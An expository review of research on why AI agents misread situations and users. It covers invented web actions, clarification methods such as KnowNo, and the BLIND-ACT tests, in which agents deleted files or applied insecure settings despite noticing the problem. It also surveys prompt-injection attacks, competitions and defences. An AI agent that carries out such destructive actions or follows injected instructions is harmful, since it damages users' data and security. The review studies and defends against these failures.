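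The description reduced misreadings. On average, o1 misjudged the result of 21.7% of its actions with photographs, 26.8% with added depth and 4.9% with the description. In the errors that remained, o1 contradicted the text it had just received. However, it took longer to solve the puzzle with the description, although with ten runs of each kind the difference in speed could be due to chance.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. To test this, they simulated the lockbox in text and, with a fixed probability, told the model the opposite of what its action had done, such as that a part had not moved when it had. The false reports did not change the puzzle. They used GPT-4o to save money and ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates from 0% to 60%. With no false reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Success peaked at roughly 20 of 30 (about 2.85 times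 that rate) when 40% of the reports were false, and then declined.

An agent that made the best use of its observations would never do worse with accurate reports than with scrambled ones, because it could always scramble an accurate report itself. A yes-or-no report that is false 40% of the time also contains only about 3% as much information as a reliable one, if both answers are equally likely. Learning more about the puzzle therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o succeeded more often.

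The proposed explanation is that false reports interrupted repetitive behaviour. Zenkri and Brock counted an action loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions was repeated within a trial. Loops were most common with accurate reports, at about 80%, and about a quarter less common when 40% of reports were false. More loops were associated with less success (r = −0.69, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When a part fails to move, an accurate description stays the same, so the model has no new reason to try something else. A false report changes the description and may break the loop. They infer that success with poor observations does not necessarily indicate good reasoning, because one fault may happen to offset another.

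The correlation doesn't establish that loops caused the failures. Failure may also produce loops, because successful trials end early and leave less time for repetition. The definition of a loop is also so broad that an agent choosing among four parts at random for 20 actions would repeat some three-action sequence in roughly three trials out of four. The researchers call loops a candidate mechanism and caution that a simulation with GPT-4o can't directly explain how o1 behaved on the robot. Neither model is current. A more direct test would keep every report accurate but have the harness block repeated sequences, and check whether success still rose.

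### Buttons that are not there

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of failure inside a model, whereas the lockbox study had to infer it from behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal calculations. The researchers studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, and the researchers counted any action it chose that wasn't on the list as invented.

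Of the model's 2,071 actions in 300 runs, 32.6% targeted elements it had invented. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a used-car site, it tried to type into a search box that was not in the list of page elements, although the list included a "Shop" link it could have clicked. The invented elements most often had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which described the model's strategy rather than anything on the page.

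The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict whether the next action would be invented. The probe could partly predict this error before the model had written a word. Its AUC was 0.80, which means that, given a random invented action and a random valid one, it would pick out the invented one 80% of the time.

They then shifted the network's internal values along the direction a probe had identified, a method called *steering*. At its most effective, steering corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At the original proportions of invented and valid actions, this would reduce invented actions from about 33% to about 10% of the total. The study counts every listed action as valid, so a corrected action could still be wrong for the task.

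These results only partly explain the errors. Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the list of actions in a different format, which suggests that the direction was tied to the format as well as to the error. They also searched for parts of the network responsible for the errors, but the best combination of adjustments fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. Disrupting the model's internal representation of the list could change its choice, so the model was using the list, but the researchers could not identify which feature of the list caused the errors. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could have taken the name from its history rather than the list.

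On this evidence, the problem looks more like committing to a plan too early than being unable to read. Because most shopping sites have a search box, the model may expect one so strongly that it settles on using it and gives too little weight to a list that lacks it. The study did not test this explanation directly. A harness can catch an invented element by comparing the action with the list.

### What tests with known answers leave out

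Several of these studies removed ambiguous cases so that they could score the rest. *OSWorld 2.0* dropped tasks that remained ambiguous after revision. Zhang and colleagues kept only snapshots with enough evidence for a correct action, and Liu and colleagues kept only terminal questions with a clear answer, including "nobody could tell". These choices are sensible, but they exclude situations in which two careful people would disagree about what was happening, given the same evidence.

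Resetting the environment after each run also keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting later runs. An agent that files an expense claim wrongly in a test starts the next run with clean records. In a real office, the bad claim would remain and might mislead the agent a week later. Real websites also change their layouts and block automated visitors, which the benchmark's imitation sites are designed not to do.

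A score based on the final state can also miss damage that nobody thought to check for. *OSWorld 2.0* adds separate checks for side effects to some tasks. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site along with a secret access key. In another, an agent correctly noted that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space but made the poor choice to download 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

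High scores may also depend on familiarity with a particular test. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models by trial and error in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. After training on simulated household tasks, the larger model's success on such tasks rose from 26.6% to 92.0%, but its average gain in the other four environments was only 3.1 percentage points. Training it in a simple grid world lowered its score on a shopping site from 28.6% to 10.3%. The environments differed in subject matter, observations and permitted actions. Training on several environments gave better overall results, so models with broader training may transfer better.

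Researchers can test agents in open environments if they ask a narrow enough question. Aghzal and colleagues could identify invented actions on live websites because they only had to check each action against a list. To judge whether a listed action was correct, they would also have needed to know what each site contained and what the user wanted.

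## Experiments on inferring what the user wants

To test how well an agent reads a web page, researchers can compare its answers with the page. To test how well it reads a user, they need to know what the user meant, and the request often doesn't settle that. Suppose someone tells an office assistant to "clean up the old files" in a shared project folder. The request fits at least five intents:

| What the user may want | Context that would support it | Cost if the agent wrongly acts on it |
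|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files and duplicates | The disk is nearly full, and the folder is full of installers and copies | Usually small, because people can download or recreate most of them |
| Move finished work to an archive | An archive folder already holds earlier projects | Some broken links and confused colleagues, until the agent moves the files back |
| Delete everything beyond a certain age | A company rule names a retention period | Possibly very high, if the only copy of a contract is among the files |
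| Delete drafts and keep final versions | File names end in "v1", "v2" and "final" | High if the file named "final" is not the latest version |
| Sort and rename files without removing any | The user has complained about not finding things | Small, though the disk stays full |

"Old" could also refer to when someone created a file, last changed it or last opened it. In a shared folder, some of the files belong to other people.

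The agent can resolve some of this uncertainty by checking file dates, free disk space and the archive folder, but it probably can't find out that a colleague plans to reuse last year's drafts. It can then guess, ask, or choose an action that does little harm whatever the user meant, such as moving the likely candidates to a folder from which the user can restore them. In theory, it should ask when guessing is likely to do more harm than interrupting the user.

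### KnowNo, a rule for when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know", an early and unusually exact method from robotics for making this decision. In one example, a kitchen robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. These confidence values can be badly wrong. KnowNo corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold.

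Suppose a developer has nine past requests whose users explained what they meant. The model's confidence in the correct option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The developer wants a confidence threshold that the correct option passes at least 80% of the time. The rule is to add one to the number of requests, multiply by 0.8 and round up, which gives eight. The threshold is therefore the eighth-highest confidence, 0.30.

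For "clean up the old files", the model might give 0.48 to archiving, 0.34 to deleting temporary files, 0.12 to deleting everything over a year old, 0.04 to deleting drafts and 0.02 to the unlisted option. Two options pass the threshold, so the agent asks the user to choose between them. If the user had written "delete the temporary files" and one option had a confidence of 0.93, only that option would pass and the agent would act without asking. A developer who wanted 90% instead of 80% would have to lower the threshold to the ninth value, 0.10. The agent would then also offer the option of deleting everything over a year old.

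The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones, the confidence in its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and eight of those places are at or above the threshold. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, though a poor model will keep more options and ask more often.

In this simple form, the 80% is an average over all the sets of past cases the developer might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled examples and a stricter version, which has a 99% chance of holding for the particular set in use. For tasks with several steps, they score a whole sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step.

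The guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the calibration examples, the person answers truthfully, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It applies to all requests together, not to each kind, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time could still fail at most requests involving metal bowls if those are rare. All failures also count equally, whether the robot misplaces an apple or starts a fire in the microwave.

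In tests with a real kitchen robot and a planning target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its guarantee doesn't cover the robot's movements. It asked for help in 67% of the trials, compared with 81% for a simpler method with the same planning success. Without help, the robot completed 51% of the tasks. In a food-sorting task where the model had only some of the user's preferences, KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The main model, PaLM 2, is long obsolete. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, KnowNo still met its planning target but asked for help 86% of the time.

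A general office assistant is harder to calibrate because its requests vary so much. More recent work often relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model rate its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request, since a single score can't distinguish a hard task from an unclear one. The method did best on two modified benchmarks with several of the five models tested, but the author considers prompt-based methods like this one proofs of concept.

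### Removing information from software tasks

Software tasks suit experiments on missing information because tests can check the result. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real software issues as vague summaries. Agents received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full issue. In the third condition, the prompt required agents to ask the user questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many issues as it did with the full text, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many. Every model did significantly better in this condition than with the summary alone, but significantly worse than with the full issue.

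The summaries were vaguer than most real requests. Naturally underspecified issues include error messages, code or links more often than the summaries did, so the experiment probably overstates how much information a typical user leaves out.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 285 variants of tasks from three benchmarks by removing one or two pieces of information at a time, such as a threshold or the name of a data source. They then ran agents on the variants to see whether each gap mattered. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made 300 tasks, half in programming and half in database queries, with three to five gaps each. Most of these gaps appear only once the agent starts working. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" looks complete until the agent finds that the database doesn't define "quick". Both teams work at Scale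 AI.

The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The tool-use results come from Pu and colleagues, and the rest from Trinh and colleagues.

| Tasks | Model | Full request | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Tool use | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% |
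| Database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | near 0% | 39.3% |
| Database queries | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | near 0% | 17.3% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | near 0% | 9.4% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | near 0% | 1.3% |

The losses partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. Pu and colleagues kept only tool-use tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all do with full information, and agents had failed every trial run on half of the variants they used. Trinh and colleagues discarded tasks that agents could complete without asking. The last column is more informative. On tool use, asking recovered 31 of the 53 points that Opus 4.5 had lost and 21 of the 49 for Gemini 3 Flash.

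Despite their low scores, the agents in the last four rows noticed some of the gaps. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but it had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in a typical task in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the gaps, and no model resolved even 40% of those in the programming tasks.

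Agents sometimes don't need to ask the user because the answer is in the environment. On the programming tasks in Pu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 79% of the time without access to a user. When it could ask a user questions, it did so in 11% of runs, and its success rate didn't improve. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

### Noticing that something is missing

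To measure only whether agents detect missing details, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave them either a full issue or a summary and recorded whether they asked any questions in the first three turns. With a neutral prompt that allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing for 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary questions for 8% of the full issues. When it was told that success depended on having all the details, these rates fell to 18% and 3%.

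Stronger encouragement didn't help every model. It can make a model ask more often without making it better at telling when it needs to. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions on 36% of the full issues, up from none with the neutral prompt. Llama 3.1 asked on nearly every issue, including 93% of the full ones, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

Vague wording may be harder for agents to notice than a detail that is missing entirely. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confidently make a wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail sometimes prompted them to ask. "Old files" is vague in the same way, since an agent can always find some files that fit it.

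Agents can also fail after recognising that they lack information. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in what they knew, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to *alignment*, one of its three categories, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The GPT failures are misreadings, but submitting a known guess is a bad choice that a better detector of missing information would not prevent.

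### Serving a user under a written policy

A customer-service agent has to work out what the customer wants and whether company policy allows it. τ-bench tests both with a simulated customer, a policy document and tools for changing records. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), and each has only one correct outcome under the policy. Software checks whether the final database matches the correct one and, according to *Counsel* (2026), whether the agent confirmed any required details, such as the price.

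The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom setting where only the customer can take some steps. The agent might have to ask the customer to restart a phone and then rely on their description of what happened. If the customer misreads the situation, the agent can misread it too.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the τ²-bench tasks it uses into those where the agent must make a change and those where it must refuse. On a refusal task, an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct, whether or not it understood the policy. The benchmark's additional natural-language checks may catch some of the cases where it didn't.

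Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different models to simulate customers. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, while *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the original retail tasks. On those tasks, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that changing only the model that plays the customer could shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

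Scores also depend on how crashed runs are counted. *MAD-OPD* follows the benchmark's default and leaves them out, as long as at least 90% of runs finish normally. If 10% crash and the agent succeeds in 80% of the rest, its score is 80%, but it would be 72% if crashes counted as failures. Some crashes come from the agent's own malformed tool calls, so leaving them out can overstate how well the agent performs.

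### Pursuing a request regardless of context

Sometimes the request is clear, but the context gives an obvious reason not to carry it out. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to go ahead anyway *blind goal-directedness*. They tested nine models for it with BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks on a virtual desktop computer, divided equally among three kinds of problem.

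In some tasks, a harmless request becomes harmful in context. One user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment, but the file contains a death threat. Other tasks are ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted every file. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or reserving 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk. Some agents responded to the disk request with commands that left the virtual computer unable to start.

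On average, the models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the unwanted action in 41.3%. They intended unwanted actions most often in contradictory or impossible tasks (87.4%) but completed them least often there (28.9%), since nearly half of those tasks could not be completed. Claude Opus 4 intended unwanted actions least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5%. The small Llama 3.2 model intended them in 88.8% of tasks but completed them in only 17.7%, so its lack of skill made it look safer than it was.

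A prompt that told agents to consider safety and feasibility, and to pause and reflect before each step, lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 84.4% to 44.4% and Claude Opus 4's from 63.3% to 21.1%. Most other models improved less.

These rates don't estimate how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier. The language model that judged the results, o4-mini, agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time, but that comparison covered only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. BLIND-ACT contains no ordinary tasks for comparison, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The improvement from prompting could therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to act, which would be a nuisance to real users. The agents also had no user to ask which script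 to run, and could only use the mouse and keyboard, declare the task finished or give up.

The researchers' examples include both misreadings and bad choices. An agent that runs a script without opening it has a false belief about what the script does. In two other examples, the model did not lack information. When asked to open up the confidential files, o4-mini wrote that the setting was insecure and named a safer one, then applied the insecure setting. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the disk request was unrealistic but continued because the user had asked for it.

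### Should agents ask more often?

The experiments with missing information give a strong reason for agents to ask more questions. In Pu and colleagues' tool-use tasks, agents recovered much of their lost performance by asking one or two questions per run. The worst performers in Trinh and colleagues' study were usually those that found the fewest gaps in the information. Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It became better at finding gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. However, they tested the model on only 30 unseen tasks in each field.

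Pu and colleagues point out that asking the user a question interrupts them and stops the work until they answer, and that too many questions wear away trust. Some of their results suggest that many questions bring little benefit. On a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked something in 87% of runs and gained 6.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% and gained 4.8. Across all the benchmarks, a language-model judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking more than necessary in 38% of the runs where it asked questions.

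In another test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions over 300 runs in the first case and 124 in the second. Asking raised its partial credit by an average of 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Cutting the questions by more than half therefore lost about a third of the benefit. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the executive's time is worth and how much harm a wrong result would do, neither of which the experiment measured.

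Training an agent to ask questions requires weighing useful questions against useless ones, at least implicitly. Trinh and colleagues gave their model 0.3 points for a relevant question and took away 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. Under this scheme, asking a question raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, even before counting a further reward for finding more of the gaps. A user who received three useless questions for every useful one might well stop reading them. None of these experiments tests this, because their simulated users read every question with equal care. Records of how often people answer or interrupt deployed agents are better evidence.

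Better questions could ease the conflict. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and obtained only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a person reporting a fault would not know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies which missing details affect the result and whether users can supply them. In the old-files example, "Should I move these 40 finished projects to the archive?" is easier to answer than a question about which date field to use.

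### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users make these experiments cheap and repeatable, but they behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a 2026 study, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more like one another and more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably.

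Such differences can remove the difficulty a test is meant to measure. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent then passes without showing that it would have known to ask.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An agent that scores well with simulated users may therefore serve some groups of real users noticeably worse.

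In the experiments with missing information, the simulated user also has a complete written answer from the start, which real users may not have. Someone who asks for a clean-up may not decide what "old" means until the agent shows them a list. They may also approve the list without reading it and discover a month later that a contract is gone. To study this, researchers would have to let agents work on people's own folders, with backups, and ask the owners some weeks later whether anything was missing.

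## Tests with misleading inputs

Most of the errors in the experiments so far came from ordinary pages and vague requests. Researchers also test agents with inputs designed to cause a misreading. These tests don't measure an average error rate, which a researcher would estimate by sampling the pages an agent normally encounters and counting its mistakes. An attacker instead searches for a page the agent misreads and reuses it. An agent that misreads one page in 100,000 may be good enough for everyday browsing, but if an attacker finds that page, the agent could fail every time it opens the page.

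A successful attack shows that a failure is possible under the conditions of the test. How often it happens elsewhere depends on how many people try, what they know about the agent and whether their material can reach it. Repeated attempts also make success more likely, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

### From a mislabelled sign to a wrong manoeuvre

The best-known experiments with physical objects, from 2017 and 2018, used stop signs. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real sign, in a pattern computed to fool an image classifier from different viewpoints. The classifier gave the sign the wrong label the researchers had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), it mistook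 the stop sign for a speed limit sign.

A classifier only has to label a picture, whereas a car needs a detector that first finds the sign in a whole street scene. A reply to the sticker experiments, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), found that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, but other researchers soon designed attacks that did. However, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) objects that many studies develop their attacks on image classification and adapt them to traffic signs afterwards, which limits how much they establish about real roads.

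A car may still act correctly when its detector is fooled. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the car approaches the altered sign for three seconds. At the rate in the field test, the detector would misread about 25 of the 30 frames. The car may still stop if its tracker keeps a stop sign in memory after recognising it in a few frames. A tracker that goes by the majority of frames will settle on the wrong label and become more confident in it. A map that lists the stop sign could override the camera, but a new or temporary sign wouldn't be on the map.

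Other sensors can correct only some deceptions. Lidar can't normally read signs, so combining it with a camera would do little for a car that had mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The combination would help more if someone projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, since lidar should detect nobody there. False laser echoes could produce the reverse conflict, where lidar detects an obstacle but the camera shows an empty road. The car then has to decide which sensor to trust, and braking hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist can itself cause a crash.

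To find out which of these outcomes would follow, experimenters have to test the complete vehicle, with its tracker, map and other sensors, rather than one network or one sensor. They have to record the steering and braking as well as the detector's labels.

### Why data can work as a command

An attacker can mislead a language-model agent in plain language. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and the basic weakness remains because commands and data still share one context window. Programmers can pass commands and data to a database separately, so that it never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model has to use the content, position and labels of words to infer which ones carry the user's authority, and an attacker can imitate some of these cues.

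An attacker's goal doesn't have to look suspicious. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Text in a fake marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

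An attack success rate counts both misreadings and bad choices. This agent may have misread the user's intent by taking the attacker's words for part of the job, or it may have recognised that the words came from a stranger and made the bad choice to follow them anyway.

### Written signs and a robot arm

A robot that uses a vision-language model can pick up instructions through its camera. *CHAI* (2025) describes attacks that place readable signs in a scene to influence the plan the model writes before the robot or vehicle moves. Unlike the network that mislabeled what was in front of it because of the stop-sign stickers, a model shown a CHAI sign may read every word correctly and go wrong only by acting on them.

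*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports two demonstrations with a real robot arm controlled by a GPT-4o agent. In one, a phrase in a nearby artwork resembled a warning, and the agent raised a false safety alert and refused a legitimate request. In the other, a user asked the agent to put a toy rabbit in a box without knowing about a handwritten note that said the paint was still wet. The agent ignored the note and moved the toy.

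Ignoring all text in the scene would have prevented the first error but guaranteed the second. The researchers' system checks whether the text is relevant to the task, and it handled both cases correctly. Two demonstrations with an old model don't show how often either error occurs, and the consequences here were mild. A self-driving vehicle has the same difficulty with a handwritten "road closed" sign, which might be a prank or the only warning of a collapsed bridge.

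### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Much of the research on defending software agents uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) lists 97 user tasks in AgentDojo's four settings: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in banking. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals produces 949 test cases in the version that *SecOPD* (2026) used.

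In each case, a tool returns material containing an injected instruction. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. An agent might do both in the same run, for example by paying the user's rent and also sending money to a stranger.

The score for completed tasks can be misleading. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the injected text replaces the contents of the bill. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the agent then lacks the information it needs to pay, even if it resists the attack.

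A more serious problem is that the standard attacks are fixed, so a defence can do well against them and fail against slightly different ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises when they fail. With an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the fixed attack's success rate close to its minimum, but the adaptive attacks regained success against four of those five.

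### Success rates and the number of attempts

Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks written by people through a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attempt usually had to trigger a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

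Altogether, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2% of attempts. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about 68,000, of which 12.8% succeeded. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to the same models with it on.

Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world. But the true upper bound is higher, because stronger attackers can do better than the contestants. OpenAI built a copy of the competition for GPT-Red, a model it trains to find such attacks. GPT-Red succeeded at least once against GPT-5.1 in 84%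 of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), it practised in a simulation, then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine. It cut the price of one item to 50 cents, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

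Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The first four rows of the table come from a Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last two rows come from VentureBeat articles on Anthropic's earlier reports and describe models without added safeguards.

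| Model | Test | Success with one attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% | Not given |
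| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |

The setting can affect an attack's chance of success as much as the model does. A single attack on Opus 4.8 was about 14 times as likely to succeed in the coding test as in the Gray Swan benchmark. Persistent attacks on Opus 4.6 usually succeeded when it operated a screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment.

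One also can't calculate the effect of repeated attempts from the success rate of the first. If every attempt on the screen-based agent had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that the attacker failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

In OpenAI's own test environments, the average success rate of indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6 ranged from 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, these rates don't give the probability of a breach in everyday use. They also aren't comparable with the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the table, because that test allows 15 attempts and uses different scenarios.

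The lowest figure comes from web browsing, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if these were a random sample of possible scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of them, and attackers have no reason to choose at random. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But in a separate comparison, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model, so resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests seem to be different skills.

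### Training the model

One way to defend an agent is to train its model to resist attacks. OpenAI trains an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside models that defend against it. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting while still finishing their original tasks. One type of attack fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but fools GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals, though it ran those tests itself.

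Training agents on more attacks can leave them easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack in slightly different words.

A defence can also damage unrelated skills. *SecOPD*, which presents another training method, examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved but the defended model was marked wrong on. In 20 of them, the defended model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer. Only four contained a reasoning error, and 12 had correct answers that the scoring software failed to recognise. The audit left out problems that only the defended model solved, so it doesn't show the net effect on accuracy, but users would notice a model answering a different question.

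### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Other defences change what the model reads rather than the model itself. *Spotlighting* marks outside material so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. A simpler method repeats the user's request after each tool result. A detector scans the results for injected instructions and can withhold them from the model.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* measured what share of AgentDojo tasks a GPT-4o agent completed under a fixed attack. It completed 60.9% with no defence, 66.2% with spotlighting, 69.9% when the harness repeated the request, and 32.0% with the detector. Much of that drop probably occurs because the detector withholds suspicious emails, including any information in them that the user needs. A security team that looked only at successful attacks could therefore choose a defence that nearly halves the number of tasks the agent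 completes.

Safeguards around the model reduce the risk but don't remove it. In the coding test, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. For the screen-based agent with Opus 4.6, they cut the rate at which an attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Limiting what the agent may do

A third group of defences restricts the model's actions in case it is fooled. Progent, the only one of the five defences compared in *AutoDojo* that held up, checks tool calls against rules about what the agent may do. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) proposes holding an agent to a workflow agreed in advance. Microsoft's FIDES, described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, controls how information flows through the agent and enforces its limits with fixed rules instead of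 the model's judgement.

These methods don't depend on the model recognising an attack, which is probably why rewording the attack is less effective against them. But they also make the assistant less flexible. If a user asks it to pay whatever the latest invoice requires, the invoice has to influence the payment, so a rule that blocks all such influence also blocks the task. To measure this loss of flexibility fairly, researchers would need to include tasks whose steps the user can't specify in advance.

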